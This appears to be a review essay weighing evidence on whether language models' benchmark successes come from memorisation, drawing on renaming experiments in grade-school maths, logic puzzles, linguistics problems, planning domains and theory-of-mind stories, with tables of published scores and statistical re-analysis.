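Only the name changes are pure renaming. A faithful renaming *f* of the positive whole numbers would have to preserve the arithmetic:

*f(x + y)* = *f(x)* + *f(y)* and *f(xy)* = *f(x)f(y)*

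The first condition gives *f(n)* = *n* × *f(1)*. The second gives *f(1)* = *f(1)*², so *f(1)* must be 1, and *f* leaves every number unchanged. Changing the numbers in a word problem therefore always creates a new sum, even if the method stays the same. The new sum may also be harder, though Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the numbers in similar ranges to limit this.

Changing names barely lowered the average score, so the study's renaming test gives the view little support. The results from changing numbers are relevant to a broader version of the view, in which models memorise sequences of steps as well as particular solutions. Mirzadeh and colleagues propose that models "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". They grant that this goes beyond memorising words, because models can match fairly abstract steps.

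They also made two changes that go well beyond renaming. First, they added clauses that require more work, such as a further price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills in a question about the price of a phone call. Second, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

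The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that every model did worse with new names and numbers, but o1-mini's score rose by 1.5 points. The drops are mostly small for the stronger models, and the researchers concede that their results would not be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

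The irrelevant clause hurt performance far more, and worked examples helped little. The researchers showed models eight solutions to other versions of the same question, all without the distracting clause. Some weaker models improved, but others still made the mistake even though the examples showed the right steps. They seem to turn every number in a question into an operation. This is good evidence that the models read carelessly, but it doesn't show whether they depend on names.

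In the Alice in Wonderland problem, Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, since Alice is also his sister. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) wrote four versions with different numbers, none above seven. They gave GPT-4 each version 60 times in each of three prompt styles. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother.

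Both versions contain the numbers four and one, so unfamiliar numbers can't explain the difference. Difficulty with the arithmetic is also an unlikely explanation, because the models reliably answered easier control questions about the same family in all four versions. One control asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer as the original question. But the models did not reliably recognise that Alice is one of her brother's sisters.

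*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, included reasoning models such as o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. These did clearly better on average, but their accuracy still varied strongly between versions of some problems. One added problem replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends. This is closer to renaming, but not an exact match, because the researchers had to add a sentence to prevent ambiguity.

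These results show that models can fail to apply a method consistently, but they don't show that every success came from recall. Nezhurina and colleagues checked the correct answers and found that most contained correct reasoning. They explicitly decline to conclude that the models can't reason at all, and instead call the models' reasoning fragile.

### Recalled answers and background knowledge

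Recall is easier to detect with famous logic puzzles, because their complete solutions are widely available online. In the Zebra puzzle and the similar Einstein puzzle, five houses stand in a row, and each resident has a nationality, a pet, a drink and so on. About 15 clues determine who lives where. In *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, Beyer and Reed (2025) made 19 versions of each puzzle. Some keep the categories and change the items, so that the Norwegian becomes Dutch and milk becomes Mirinda. Others replace one or more of the five categories. With all five replaced, "the Norwegian is on the far left" might become "the fan of folk is on the far left".

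The researchers tested nine models and measured the fraction of the 25 cells each filled correctly. Placing the items at random within their categories would give an average score of 0.2. On the original Einstein puzzle, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were nearly perfect. Their scores fell as more categories changed, and were close to 0.2 when all five had. Replacing items within the original categories had a similar effect, even though the new clues were just as ordinary as the old. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the test, did well until more than two categories had changed.

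R1's mistakes are the best evidence of recall in the study. When only some categories had changed, it filled in the rows for the unchanged categories perfectly and made mistakes in the others. Recalling the published solution would produce this pattern, since only the unchanged rows would still be right. The clues connect the rows, so a solver that worked through them would not be expected to make mistakes only in the changed ones.

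Beyer and Reed also generated 4,250 new puzzles with ordinary words. The best of the six models they tested, Llama 3.3-70B, averaged 0.34 on puzzles with the same dimensions as the Zebra puzzle. So the open models could hardly solve a puzzle of this size in any vocabulary unless they already knew it, and changing the words of the famous puzzle exposed this. The researchers didn't test the GPT models or R1 on the new puzzles, and the renamed results come from three versions of each kind of change, so the exact scores for those models are less certain.

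*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) extends this kind of test to 1,108 disguised questions of four types. It reports similar failures in nine models, including some reasoning models, and also attributes them to heavy reliance on memorisation.

Background knowledge can also help a model that hasn't seen the problem or its answer. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LingOly-TOO*, studied this with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem gives some phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations. The student works out the grammar from these and translates more phrases. But if the language is Welsh, a model can use its knowledge of Welsh instead.

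To prevent this, the researchers swapped letters in each language's spelling. They couldn't do this at random, because the sounds of a language are often part of the puzzle. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, but *-suz* after *o* or *u*. Swapping *e* with *o* while leaving *i* unchanged would alter the puzzle by making this pattern much harder to find. Swapping both *e* and *i* for *o* and *u* preserves it. The researchers wrote separate swapping rules for every problem, and two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved the problems.

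The benchmark has 6,995 questions with answers, including up to six new spellings of each problem. Khouja and colleagues tested 15 model variations and accepted only exact answers. The best score was about 0.59 in the original spelling and fell to 0.48 in the new ones, where GPT-5 ranked first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 in the new spellings with extended reasoning and 0.30 without it.

The researchers also scored each model on its worst spelling of each problem, which reduced GPT-5's score to 0.29. This figure exaggerates the effect of spelling, because the lowest of six scores is usually below their average even if a model's mistakes are random.

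Several findings suggest that knowledge of the languages explains much of the drop. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still scored 0.08 in the original spelling, against 0.02 in the new ones. It had translated some sentences directly, including one into Welsh. Among the harder problems, scores fell most for languages with many speakers, dropping by 0.59 for both the Japanese and the Finnish problem. Scores also fell on five problems from 2025 that weren't yet online, so the models can't have memorised the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0.25 to 0.15 on these, and GPT-4o from 0.16 to 0.09.

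The new spellings also produce unusual sequences of tokens, which might confuse a model for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The researchers tested this by splitting the text into single characters for one multilingual model, Aya-23-35B. Its scores didn't improve, but they were already below 0.1, so this is weak evidence about stronger models.

Khouja and colleagues distinguish knowledge from memorisation, which matters for this view as a whole. Knowing Welsh is a real ability, although it makes a Welsh puzzle useless as a test of working out unfamiliar grammar. The drop shows that the original scores overstated how well models could do that. But GPT-5 still scored 0.48, and it's hard to see how a model could recall nearly half of the answers in spelling systems that had just been invented. When the researchers read some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, they found cases where it had correctly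 worked out the prefixes and suffixes in every spelling, but many more where it repeated itself without making progress.

### What the view predicts

In its original form, the view predicts that training on more text will raise scores on familiar versions and do little for renamed ones. This fits the models from GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 405B well. The view also predicts that a model will improve on a renamed test after the test's vocabulary becomes public, then fail again when the names are new. The random-string results for QwQ-32B partly fit the view, since the model recognised that version as Blocksworld and solved it quickly. But Kharlapenko and colleagues think that the model "genuinely attempts to discover solutions" under the names it didn't recognise. Its accuracy under some of those names was well above that of ordinary models in 2024.

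After o1, Kambhampati's group accepted that training could produce something closer to reasoning. This makes the view more plausible but harder to test, because an approximate reasoner could show either a large or a small gap under renaming. It should at least keep failing on longer problems and do worst where both the names and the type of problem are unfamiliar. A newer model that does almost as well with fresh names, across several domains and on long plans, would be strong evidence against the view. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap of about four points is the most obvious challenge to it.

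The view also predicts that training on examples will mostly help with problems that resemble them. After Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra clause, it became slightly better at such questions and worse at questions with two extra clauses. After Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Alice problems, it went from almost no correct answers to strong results on all the versions. They say this demonstrates how leaked test problems could create an illusion of skill.

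However, they also found that a model trained on a small number of worked solutions unrelated to the Alice problem did better on it than conventional models. Simple retrieval doesn't explain this, because the training contained no Alice problems. The model may have learned a general habit of working step by step, which would be useful under any names. A stricter test would be to train a model to solve problems in one vocabulary and then give it the same kind of problem in another. If the view is right, most of what the model learned should fail to carry over to the new vocabulary.

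## The view that many drops come from lost information or faulty tests

A score can fall after renaming even if the solver had memorised nothing. The old names may have carried information that helped it understand the rules. Or the test may be faulty, because chance, ambiguous wording and unintended changes in difficulty can all lower a score. These two arguments rest on different experiments, and it's possible to accept one and reject the other.

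### What names add to the rules

The hand in Blocksworld can hold only one block at a time, as anyone who reads "the hand is holding" and "the hand is empty" will assume. In Mystery words, this means that only one object can have pain at a time, and none has it while there is harmony. The PDDL rules never state this directly, so a solver has to work it out by comparing all four actions. Attack and feast require harmony, end it, and give one object pain. Succumb and overcome require an object with pain, remove the pain, and restore harmony. So if a problem starts with harmony and no pain, two objects can never have pain at once.

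The solver could therefore derive everything the names convey here from the rules. But deriving it takes work, and small errors accumulate over a plan. Suppose a model applies each rule correctly 99% of the time with familiar names and 95% of the time with strange ones. It will complete a ten-step plan correctly about 90% of the time with familiar names (0.99¹⁰) and about 60% with strange ones (0.95¹⁰). The gap is 30 points, although the model uses the same method in both versions.

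Those who attribute the drops to memorisation reply that the prompt states every rule, so a reasoner has all it needs. Mirzadeh and colleagues make a similar assumption about school mathematics, writing that when names and values change, "the overall reasoning steps needed to solve a question remain the same". This reply is correct about a perfect reasoner, but an imperfect one can reason and still make more mistakes when the text is harder to read, as people do.

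The reply is stronger when the drop is very large. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 35% of Blocksworld problems with ordinary names and 0.2% with Mystery words. On a six-step plan, a drop that large would require accuracy per step to fall from about 84% to 34%. A model that gets two steps in three wrong is hardly using the rules at all. Harder reading more plausibly explains gaps of 20 or 30 points.

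### An unfamiliar theme compared with no theme

Random names change two things at once. The text becomes unfamiliar, so the model can't have seen a solution in those words, and the names stop meaning anything. A costumed version changes only the first of these. Comparing all three versions therefore splits the full gap into two parts:

original − anonymised = (original − costumed) + (costumed − anonymised)

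The first part estimates the effect of an unfamiliar theme, and the second estimates the effect of missing meaning. If a model mostly recalls published solutions, its score should already fall when the theme changes. If it mostly relies on meaningful names, its score should stay about the same under the new theme and fall when numbered labels replace the names.

Stein and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-4o in seven planning domains. The model had to write one Python program that would solve every problem in a domain, which is harder than solving a single problem. In the ferry domain, for example, the program needs a loop that fetches each car, carries it across and unloads it.

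GPT-4o first described the domain in ordinary English and outlined a strategy. It tried the strategy on six small problems, then turned it into Python and ran the program on the same six. When something failed, it received an error message and had to explain the mistake before correcting it. It could write up to five initial programs and revise each one up to three times. The researchers repeated the whole process three times per domain and tested the final programs on larger problems. The table gives the percentage of these larger problems solved. With the original names, the best run scored 100% in every domain.

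| Domain | Original, average | Costumed, average | Anonymised, average | Costumed, best run | Anonymised, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ferry | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| Gripper | 100 | 67 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| Heavy | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Hiking | 33 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| Miconic | 68 | 67 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| Spanner | 33 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 35 |
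| All seven | 76 | 76 | 35 | 86 | 62 |

On average, the full gap was 41 points, all of it from missing meaning. In the best runs it was 38 points, 14 from the new theme and 24 from missing meaning. All 14 points came from Spanner, the only domain where no run with the new theme succeeded. GPT-4o wrote equally good ferry programs when a squirrel carrying nuts between trees replaced the ferry, which it could hardly have done by copying a published ferry program. Stein and colleagues conclude that models can reason about strategies "as long as the domains have a connection to real world semantics".

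The two averages are both 76% partly by luck. Many programs solve either everything or nothing, so a single run can change a domain's average by 33 points. In the costume versions, Gripper fell by that much and Hiking rose by twice as much. But Ferry and Heavy fell from 100% to almost nothing under anonymous names, a drop too large to dismiss as noise.

Changing a problem's names and setting also leaves some hints in place. A squirrel moving nuts is still moving things from one place to another, so a model could recall how transport problems usually go. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o didn't need the familiar words, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that it reuses familiar sequences of steps.

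The reply that the rules are fully stated doesn't quite apply to this task, because the program has to solve problems that the model hasn't seen and the rules don't describe. In the ferry domain, no problem starts with a car on board or specifies where the ferry must end up. Someone who reads "car" and "ferry" would probably guess this, but with numbered labels they would have only a few examples to infer it from. The names therefore add information here, although a careful programmer could write a program that covers every case without it.

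GPT-4o wrote a perfect program at least once in four of the seven anonymised domains, so meaningful names weren't always necessary, though they made success much more likely.

### Removing the names gradually

A single planning problem is a fairer test of the reply, because the prompt contains the starting state, the goal and every rule. Debnath and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5-72B, a language model without special training in long reasoning, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times. Each time they replaced a larger share of the action and predicate names with meaningless tokens.

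| Names replaced | Problems solved (of 40) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 27 | 67.5% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% |
| all | 16 | 40.0% |

With only 40 problems, the differences between neighbouring rows are unreliable, as the researchers acknowledge. The overall drop of 27.5 points is more reliable. The totals don't show which problems the model solved in each version, but a paired 95% interval would include zero only if, after the full renaming, the model had solved at least 12 of the 13 problems it originally failed, which is very unlikely.

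The extra failures came from malformed actions, which don't fit the required form, and from inapplicable actions, whose preconditions aren't met. A model that misreads the rules should produce inapplicable actions, while one that recalls Blocksworld plans might use the old names, which the validator also rejects. The main results don't separate the two kinds of error, so they don't show which explanation is right.

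Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to "semantic interpretability", meaning how easily a model can make sense of the words. Since only the words changed, their design shows that the words caused the drop, but not why. A model that relied on remembered text would also do worse as the text became less familiar, and its decline might well be gradual.

Recall less easily explains the 16 problems that the model solved without any meaningful names, but these may have been easy. The researchers used problems that a simple search could solve. Half of those in the full collection could be solved in four steps or fewer, and in about one in eight, the goal was already true at the start.

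The prompt made unfamiliar rules especially hard to use. It contained no worked example, and it told the model to return only the final list of actions, so the model couldn't write out what each action did before planning. The experiment therefore answers the reply for a model that has to interpret the rules without writing out its reasoning, but gives little evidence about one that can spend thousands of tokens working them out.

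Smaller models differed greatly in how much they depended on names. On separately generated sets of 40 problems, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B each solved 16 ordinary problems, but Gemma2-9B solved 11 renamed ones and Qwen2.5-14B solved none. None of the four models that Debnath and colleagues tested solved any problems in Logistics, a parcel-delivery domain, even though its names were ordinary.

These two experiments are less direct evidence for lost information than the earlier result in which o4-mini did far better on one task after translating the names back.

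### Chance and larger numbers

A score can depend heavily on the choice of problems. In tests by Debnath and colleagues, switching from one set of ordinary Blocksworld problems to another changed Qwen 2.5-72B's success rate more than replacing familiar names with meaningless ones did.

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the variation in scores among GSM-Symbolic's 50 sets of new questions as a sign of fragile reasoning. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *towards more rigorous evaluations*, argue that we should expect such variation unless a model never makes an arithmetic mistake.

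If a model has the same chance *p* of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100). For Gemma2-9B, which averaged about 79%, that is roughly four points, so its scores on fifty sets would typically span about 18 points from best to worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a span of just over 12 points, which chance could easily account for. The span expected from chance should be smaller than 18 points because some questions are consistently easy for the model and others consistently hard.

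Ivanova and colleagues also suspected that the new questions contained harder sums. In one published template, about a child's toys, the total was 62 in the original question but between 100 and 500 in the new ones. They measured how often two models made mistakes in plain addition and used these error rates to predict the effect of the larger numbers. For Phi-3.5-mini, the predicted chance of getting all three calculations right was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's reported drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B, the predicted difference was only 0.8 points. A single template also can't show how common the problem was.

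When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better. Across all the models together, there was weak evidence of a general decline. But the researchers didn't have the results for individual questions, so they couldn't pair each original with its new versions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the models again and did have these results. All 20 were open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. For each one, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model of the following form:

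log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × variant + *uₜ*

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, "variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and *uₜ* is the template's own offset. The coefficient *b* measures the effect of the new versions. The researchers estimated the uncertainty in *b* by redrawing the 100 templates at random 2,000 times and fitting the equation to each sample.

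The drop was significant for eight of the 20 models, and the table shows their scores in per cent. The last two columns show how many of four other prompt formats also produced a significant drop, and whether the drop in the original format remained significant after an adjustment for larger numbers.

| Model | Original questions | New versions | Alternative formats with a drop | Drop remains after adjustment |
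|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 2 | yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0 | no |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0 | no |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0 | 79.4 | 1 | no |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0 | yes |
| gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 1 | no |
| Mathstral-7B-v0.1 | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0 | yes |

Testing 20 models at the usual 5% level will produce about one false alarm on average, even if no model's performance really drops. After the researchers corrected for this, only phi-2's drop was still significant.

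The other drops may still be real. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, by about five points on average across all 20. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of five points can easily fail to reach significance. The 19 drops aren't independent evidence, because every model answered the same questions and many of the models are related. But they suggest that something made the new versions harder for these models, or the originals easier.

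Długosz and colleagues found that larger numbers were part of the reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers in a similar range, but those in the new questions were clearly larger overall. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question. A question containing 6 and 40 gets 2.4, and one containing 60 and 400 gets 4.4, so each extra digit adds about one. With this measure in the equation, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For phi-2, each extra digit lowered the odds of a correct answer by about a quarter.

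The role of prompt format is harder to interpret. The researchers rewrote the prompt's worked solutions in four formats, two in English and two in Python. With Python, the model only had to set up the calculation, and the computer did the arithmetic. In the simpler Python format, phi-2 solved 66.6% of the new versions, up from 39.7%, and did slightly better on them than on the originals. Phi-2's drop, the largest in the study, therefore seems to have come mainly from trouble with arithmetic.

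Phi-3.5-mini, however, may have learned the original questions in their standard format. With reworded English examples, the gap between its scores almost vanished (73.0% on the originals and 72.8% on the new versions), but mostly because its score on the originals fell by 14 points. Długosz and colleagues themselves found no explanation for the drops of gemma-2-9b and Mathstral other than patterns learned from training data.

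Their rerun also casts doubt on some of the original figures. In their copy of Mirzadeh and colleagues' results, Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have the same average (25.6%) and standard deviation on the new questions. Four other pairs of related models match in the same way, which suggests a copying error. In the rerun, Gemma-7b barely dropped, from 48.0% on the original questions to 47.7% on the new versions. Llama-3-8B, which had apparently improved by 13.6 points, got worse by 7.6 points. These two models account for two of the four significant differences that Ivanova and colleagues found.

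The reply that the reasoning steps stay the same is therefore right about the method, but the arithmetic changes. Larger numbers can explain some of the drops without assuming memorisation, but not all of them. Neither re-examination isolates the effect of names, which had barely lowered the average score.

### Clauses that may not be irrelevant

The largest drops in the original study came from added clauses that were supposed to make no difference. Ivanova and colleagues agreed that these drops were highly significant for every model, so chance can't explain them. But some of the clauses may have been ambiguous. If a question mentions that some apricots are unusually small, a reader may reasonably wonder whether to leave them out, since there seems to be no other reason to mention them.

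In March 2026, Benjamin Sturgeon tested this idea with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their questions with irrelevant clauses, so Sturgeon used new ones, which he later published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, and 945 were usable. Across all 945, the drop was similar to the one in the original study.

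GPT-5.5 then checked whether each of the 945 clauses was irrelevant and approved only 117. One approved clause offers a discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors, but the customer buys fewer. In one rejected clause, officials later reclassify three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which could change the total. On the questions with approved clauses, scores fell by no more than two points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

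This is a strong result against the claim that any distracting clause confuses these models. Its weakness is that language models did the judging. Other models would probably act on the clauses that GPT-5.5 judged ambiguous, so the filter may have removed the difficult questions, including ones a careful person would have found unambiguous. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, approved 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two agreed only modestly. The drops were indistinguishable from zero under either judge, which is reassuring, but human judges would make the result more convincing.

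Ambiguity also seems a poor explanation for some of the original mistakes. In the kiwi question, the five smaller kiwis still count, so subtracting them is wrong. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues avoided ambiguity by building each question from a graph of quantities that fixes which ones lead to the answer. They then added quantities that don't. These additions still significantly affected both the steps models chose and their arithmetic. Training on questions with strong distractors improved performance, even on unfamiliar kinds of question.

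The memorisation side can therefore still point to careless reading, but not to the full size of the original drops.

Some newer tests with fewer of these faults still find drops. *GSM-SEM* (2026) varies the meaning of mathematics problems as well as their wording, and people checked every question in its published sets. Scores for 14 leading models fell by about 28% on average in its strictest configuration. Human checking removes wrong answers and ambiguous questions, but it doesn't guarantee that the new questions are equally hard. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) is closer to a renaming test, because it varies the language of mathematics problems. Of the 34 models tested, the smaller ones lost 9 to 11%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed comparatively stable.

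## The view that recent models depend much less on names

A reasoning model can spend thousands of tokens working out what unfamiliar words mean before answering. Some researchers think the best of these models now work largely from the stated rules. Their view requires only that a model can still solve most of the same problems when the ordinary names are replaced, so names may still make some difference.

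### Large planning tasks in random strings

The best evidence comes from Corrêa and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in late 2025 as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. They used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. One is Blocksworld. The others involve serving sandwiches to children with allergies (Childsnack), painting floor tiles (Floortile), running a lift (Miconic), collecting samples on a planet (Rovers), pushing boxes onto targets (Sokoban), gathering spanners to tighten nuts (Spanner) and delivering packages (Transport).

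To reduce the risk of contamination, the researchers generated 45 new tasks for each domain, with the same range of sizes as in the competition. For the renamed version, they replaced the name of every action, object and kind of fact with a random string.

Each model had one attempt at each task and couldn't use tools. A single prompt contained instructions, the domain and task files, a checklist of common mistakes, and worked examples from two other domains. The model had to reply with a complete plan, which the researchers checked with the validator VAL.

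For comparison, they ran LAMA, an ordinary planner that accepts any valid plan, for up to 30 minutes per task on one processor core. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each solver completed.

| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | 2.5 |
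| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 3.9 |

The first four rows come from the 2025 version of the paper and the last from the latest version. The task sizes are the same in both, but the sampling settings differ slightly.

In late 2025 the evidence for the view was mixed. GPT-5 matched LAMA with ordinary names but fell well behind it when random strings replaced them. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nearly as many tasks with random strings as with ordinary names, but with ordinary names it had solved 50 fewer than GPT-5. Corrêa and colleagues concluded that the models still depended on names, though less than earlier models did.

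Gemini 3.1 Pro is much stronger evidence for this view. With random strings as names, it solved more tasks than GPT-5 had solved with ordinary names, and 27 more than LAMA. In the latest version of the paper, the model remains competitive with strong planners on the renamed tasks.

The share of renamed tasks a model solves is more informative here than the gap between its scores with original and new names, because a model that fails every task has a gap of zero. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 2% of Blocksworld problems in which random strings replaced the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 64% of tasks renamed with random strings, and these were much larger, some with hundreds of objects. It can't have recalled the plans, since both the tasks and the strings were new.

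### Small gaps that hide larger changes

The results for each domain show that names can matter even when the overall gap is small. In the table below, the first number in each pair is for ordinary names and the second is for random strings. LAMA's score is the same for both.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 19 → 3 | 21 → 12 | 21 → 28 |
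| Childsnack | 18 | 33 → 28 | 38 → 33 | 38 → 25 |
| Floortile | 10 | 5 → 0 | 10 → 3 | 6 → 5 |
| Miconic | 45 | 27 → 14 | 35 → 28 | 23 → 9 |
| Rovers | 34 | 9 → 5 | 14 → 10 | 6 → 8 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 10 → 0 | 15 → 7 | 9 → 5 |
| Spanner | 15 | 38 → 34 | 45 → 38 | 30 → 39 |
| Transport | 33 | 16 → 9 | 27 → 21 | 22 → 27 |

GPT-5 lost between four and nine tasks in every domain. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 32 tasks in four domains and gained 23 in the other four, a net loss of nine. Its result therefore changed on at least 55 tasks, about as many as GPT-5 lost overall. Chance probably explains some of these changes, but it is unlikely to explain the fall from 23 solved tasks to 9 in Miconic, so random strings probably made some domains harder for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

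Models and planners also do well in different domains. GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner tasks with ordinary names and 38 with random strings, while the planner LAMA solved only 15. In Miconic, LAMA solved every task, which no model in the table did. So a model whose total rivals a planner's may not be able to replace the planner in a particular domain.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with Gemini 3 Pro. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a Google DeepMind study, they rewrote Blocksworld as a puzzle about a graph, meaning a set of points joined by arrows. The table became a "root", each block became a point, and an arrow from one point to another meant that the second block was on the first. The hand became a "transfer node" that could hold one point at a time. The permitted moves still match those in Blocksworld one to one, but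 the graph version changes more than the names because it gives its rules in English instead of PDDL.

The researchers made four sets of problems of increasing size and reported results for both versions of three of the sets. The table shows how many problems Gemini 3 Pro solved in those three sets.

| What increases | Problems | Blocks | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height, number of towers and number of goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 14 |
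| Number of towers and goal blocks | 43 | 14 | 13 |
| Height of the towers | 48 | 13 | 14 |
| Total | 124 | 43 | 41 |

The totals are nearly equal, but in the first set the model often solved different problems in the two versions. Of the 18 problems in that set whose shortest plan is under 600 steps, it solved 16 as blocks and only 8 as graphs. Of the 15 longer problems, it solved none as blocks and 6 as graphs. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the graph version may encourage deeper reasoning about structure. That is possible, but it's hard to tell with one result per problem. The unfamiliar presentation seems to have made the shorter problems harder for the model, which the totals don't show.

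The successes are still impressive. One of the graph solutions has 1,284 steps. To have a 50% chance of completing it, a model must get each step right about 99.95% of the time. Most of the steps repeat a simple routine of taking the top block off a tower and putting it on the table, but the model had to find that routine in the graph's rules and keep track of hundreds of points while applying it.

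### Altered stories about beliefs

Planning suits reasoning models unusually well because a validator can supply the reward during training. It is harder to check automatically whether a model understands what a character in a story believes. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested several models on *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others think and want.

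In the classic Sally-Anne test, one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another character moves it. The solver has to predict that the first character will look in the original place, because that character doesn't know about the move. De Haan and colleagues used three versions of this story. Two changed the details but kept the general structure, so they are renamings in a loose sense. GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini all answered correctly every time. On questions about what one character believes about another's belief, only Grok-3-mini made a mistake.

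These scores fit the view but add little support, because the test is too famous and too easy for these models. The researchers note that a model might succeed by recognising the pattern of the story.

They also wrote eight stories with changes that look trivial but alter the problem. In four, Jake finds a misleading label or a road sign. In the other four, Lin moves Adu's flower while Adu is out. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, on two questions per story for the seven stories with published results.

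| What changes | Claude, no reasoning | Claude, reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jake can see through the mislabelled box | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Jake can't read the road sign | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A friend has told Jake what is in the box | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jake filled and labelled the box himself | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The flower moves from a transparent bag to an aquarium | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The flower moves from on top of a chest to on top of a suitcase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
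| Lin phones Adu about the move | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

Each of these stories changes what the character in a classic test knows or can find out, so the usual answer no longer applies and the story is not a renaming of that test. They are closer to renamings of the altered stories that Tomer Ullman published in 2023, which GPT-3 failed. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on the same principles in case recent models had seen Ullman's during training.

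Such rule changes can reveal when a model gives a familiar answer to a familiar-looking story. With reasoning turned on, Claude avoided this mistake in five of the seven stories. It failed the suitcase story, which it called "a classic false belief task", and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The expected answer is the suitcase, because Adu would see the flower on entering the room. The researchers think that solving this requires picturing the scene. The wording may also have contributed to the error, since the story says that Adu doesn't know what happened, and a reader could think the question is about where Adu looks first.

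Reasoning models may also apply the familiar pattern too widely. De Haan and colleagues cite results from a paraphrased benchmark based on the Sally-Anne test, where o1-preview answered 100% of false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of true-belief ones. GPT-4o, which doesn't have the same training in long reasoning, scored 38.5% and 80.5%. So o1-preview did well with new wording only when the usual answer was right.

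### The newest models

Claude Opus 5 is the newest model in these renaming tests. *Benchmarking large language models for parameter-level structural identifiability classification* (November 2026) gave it mathematical models of epidemics. For each parameter, such as a rate of infection, Claude had to judge whether perfect data would be enough to determine its value. The researchers then replaced the names of the parameters and variables with generic symbols. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the configurations.

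| Model | Ordinary names | Generic symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.9 | 94.7 |
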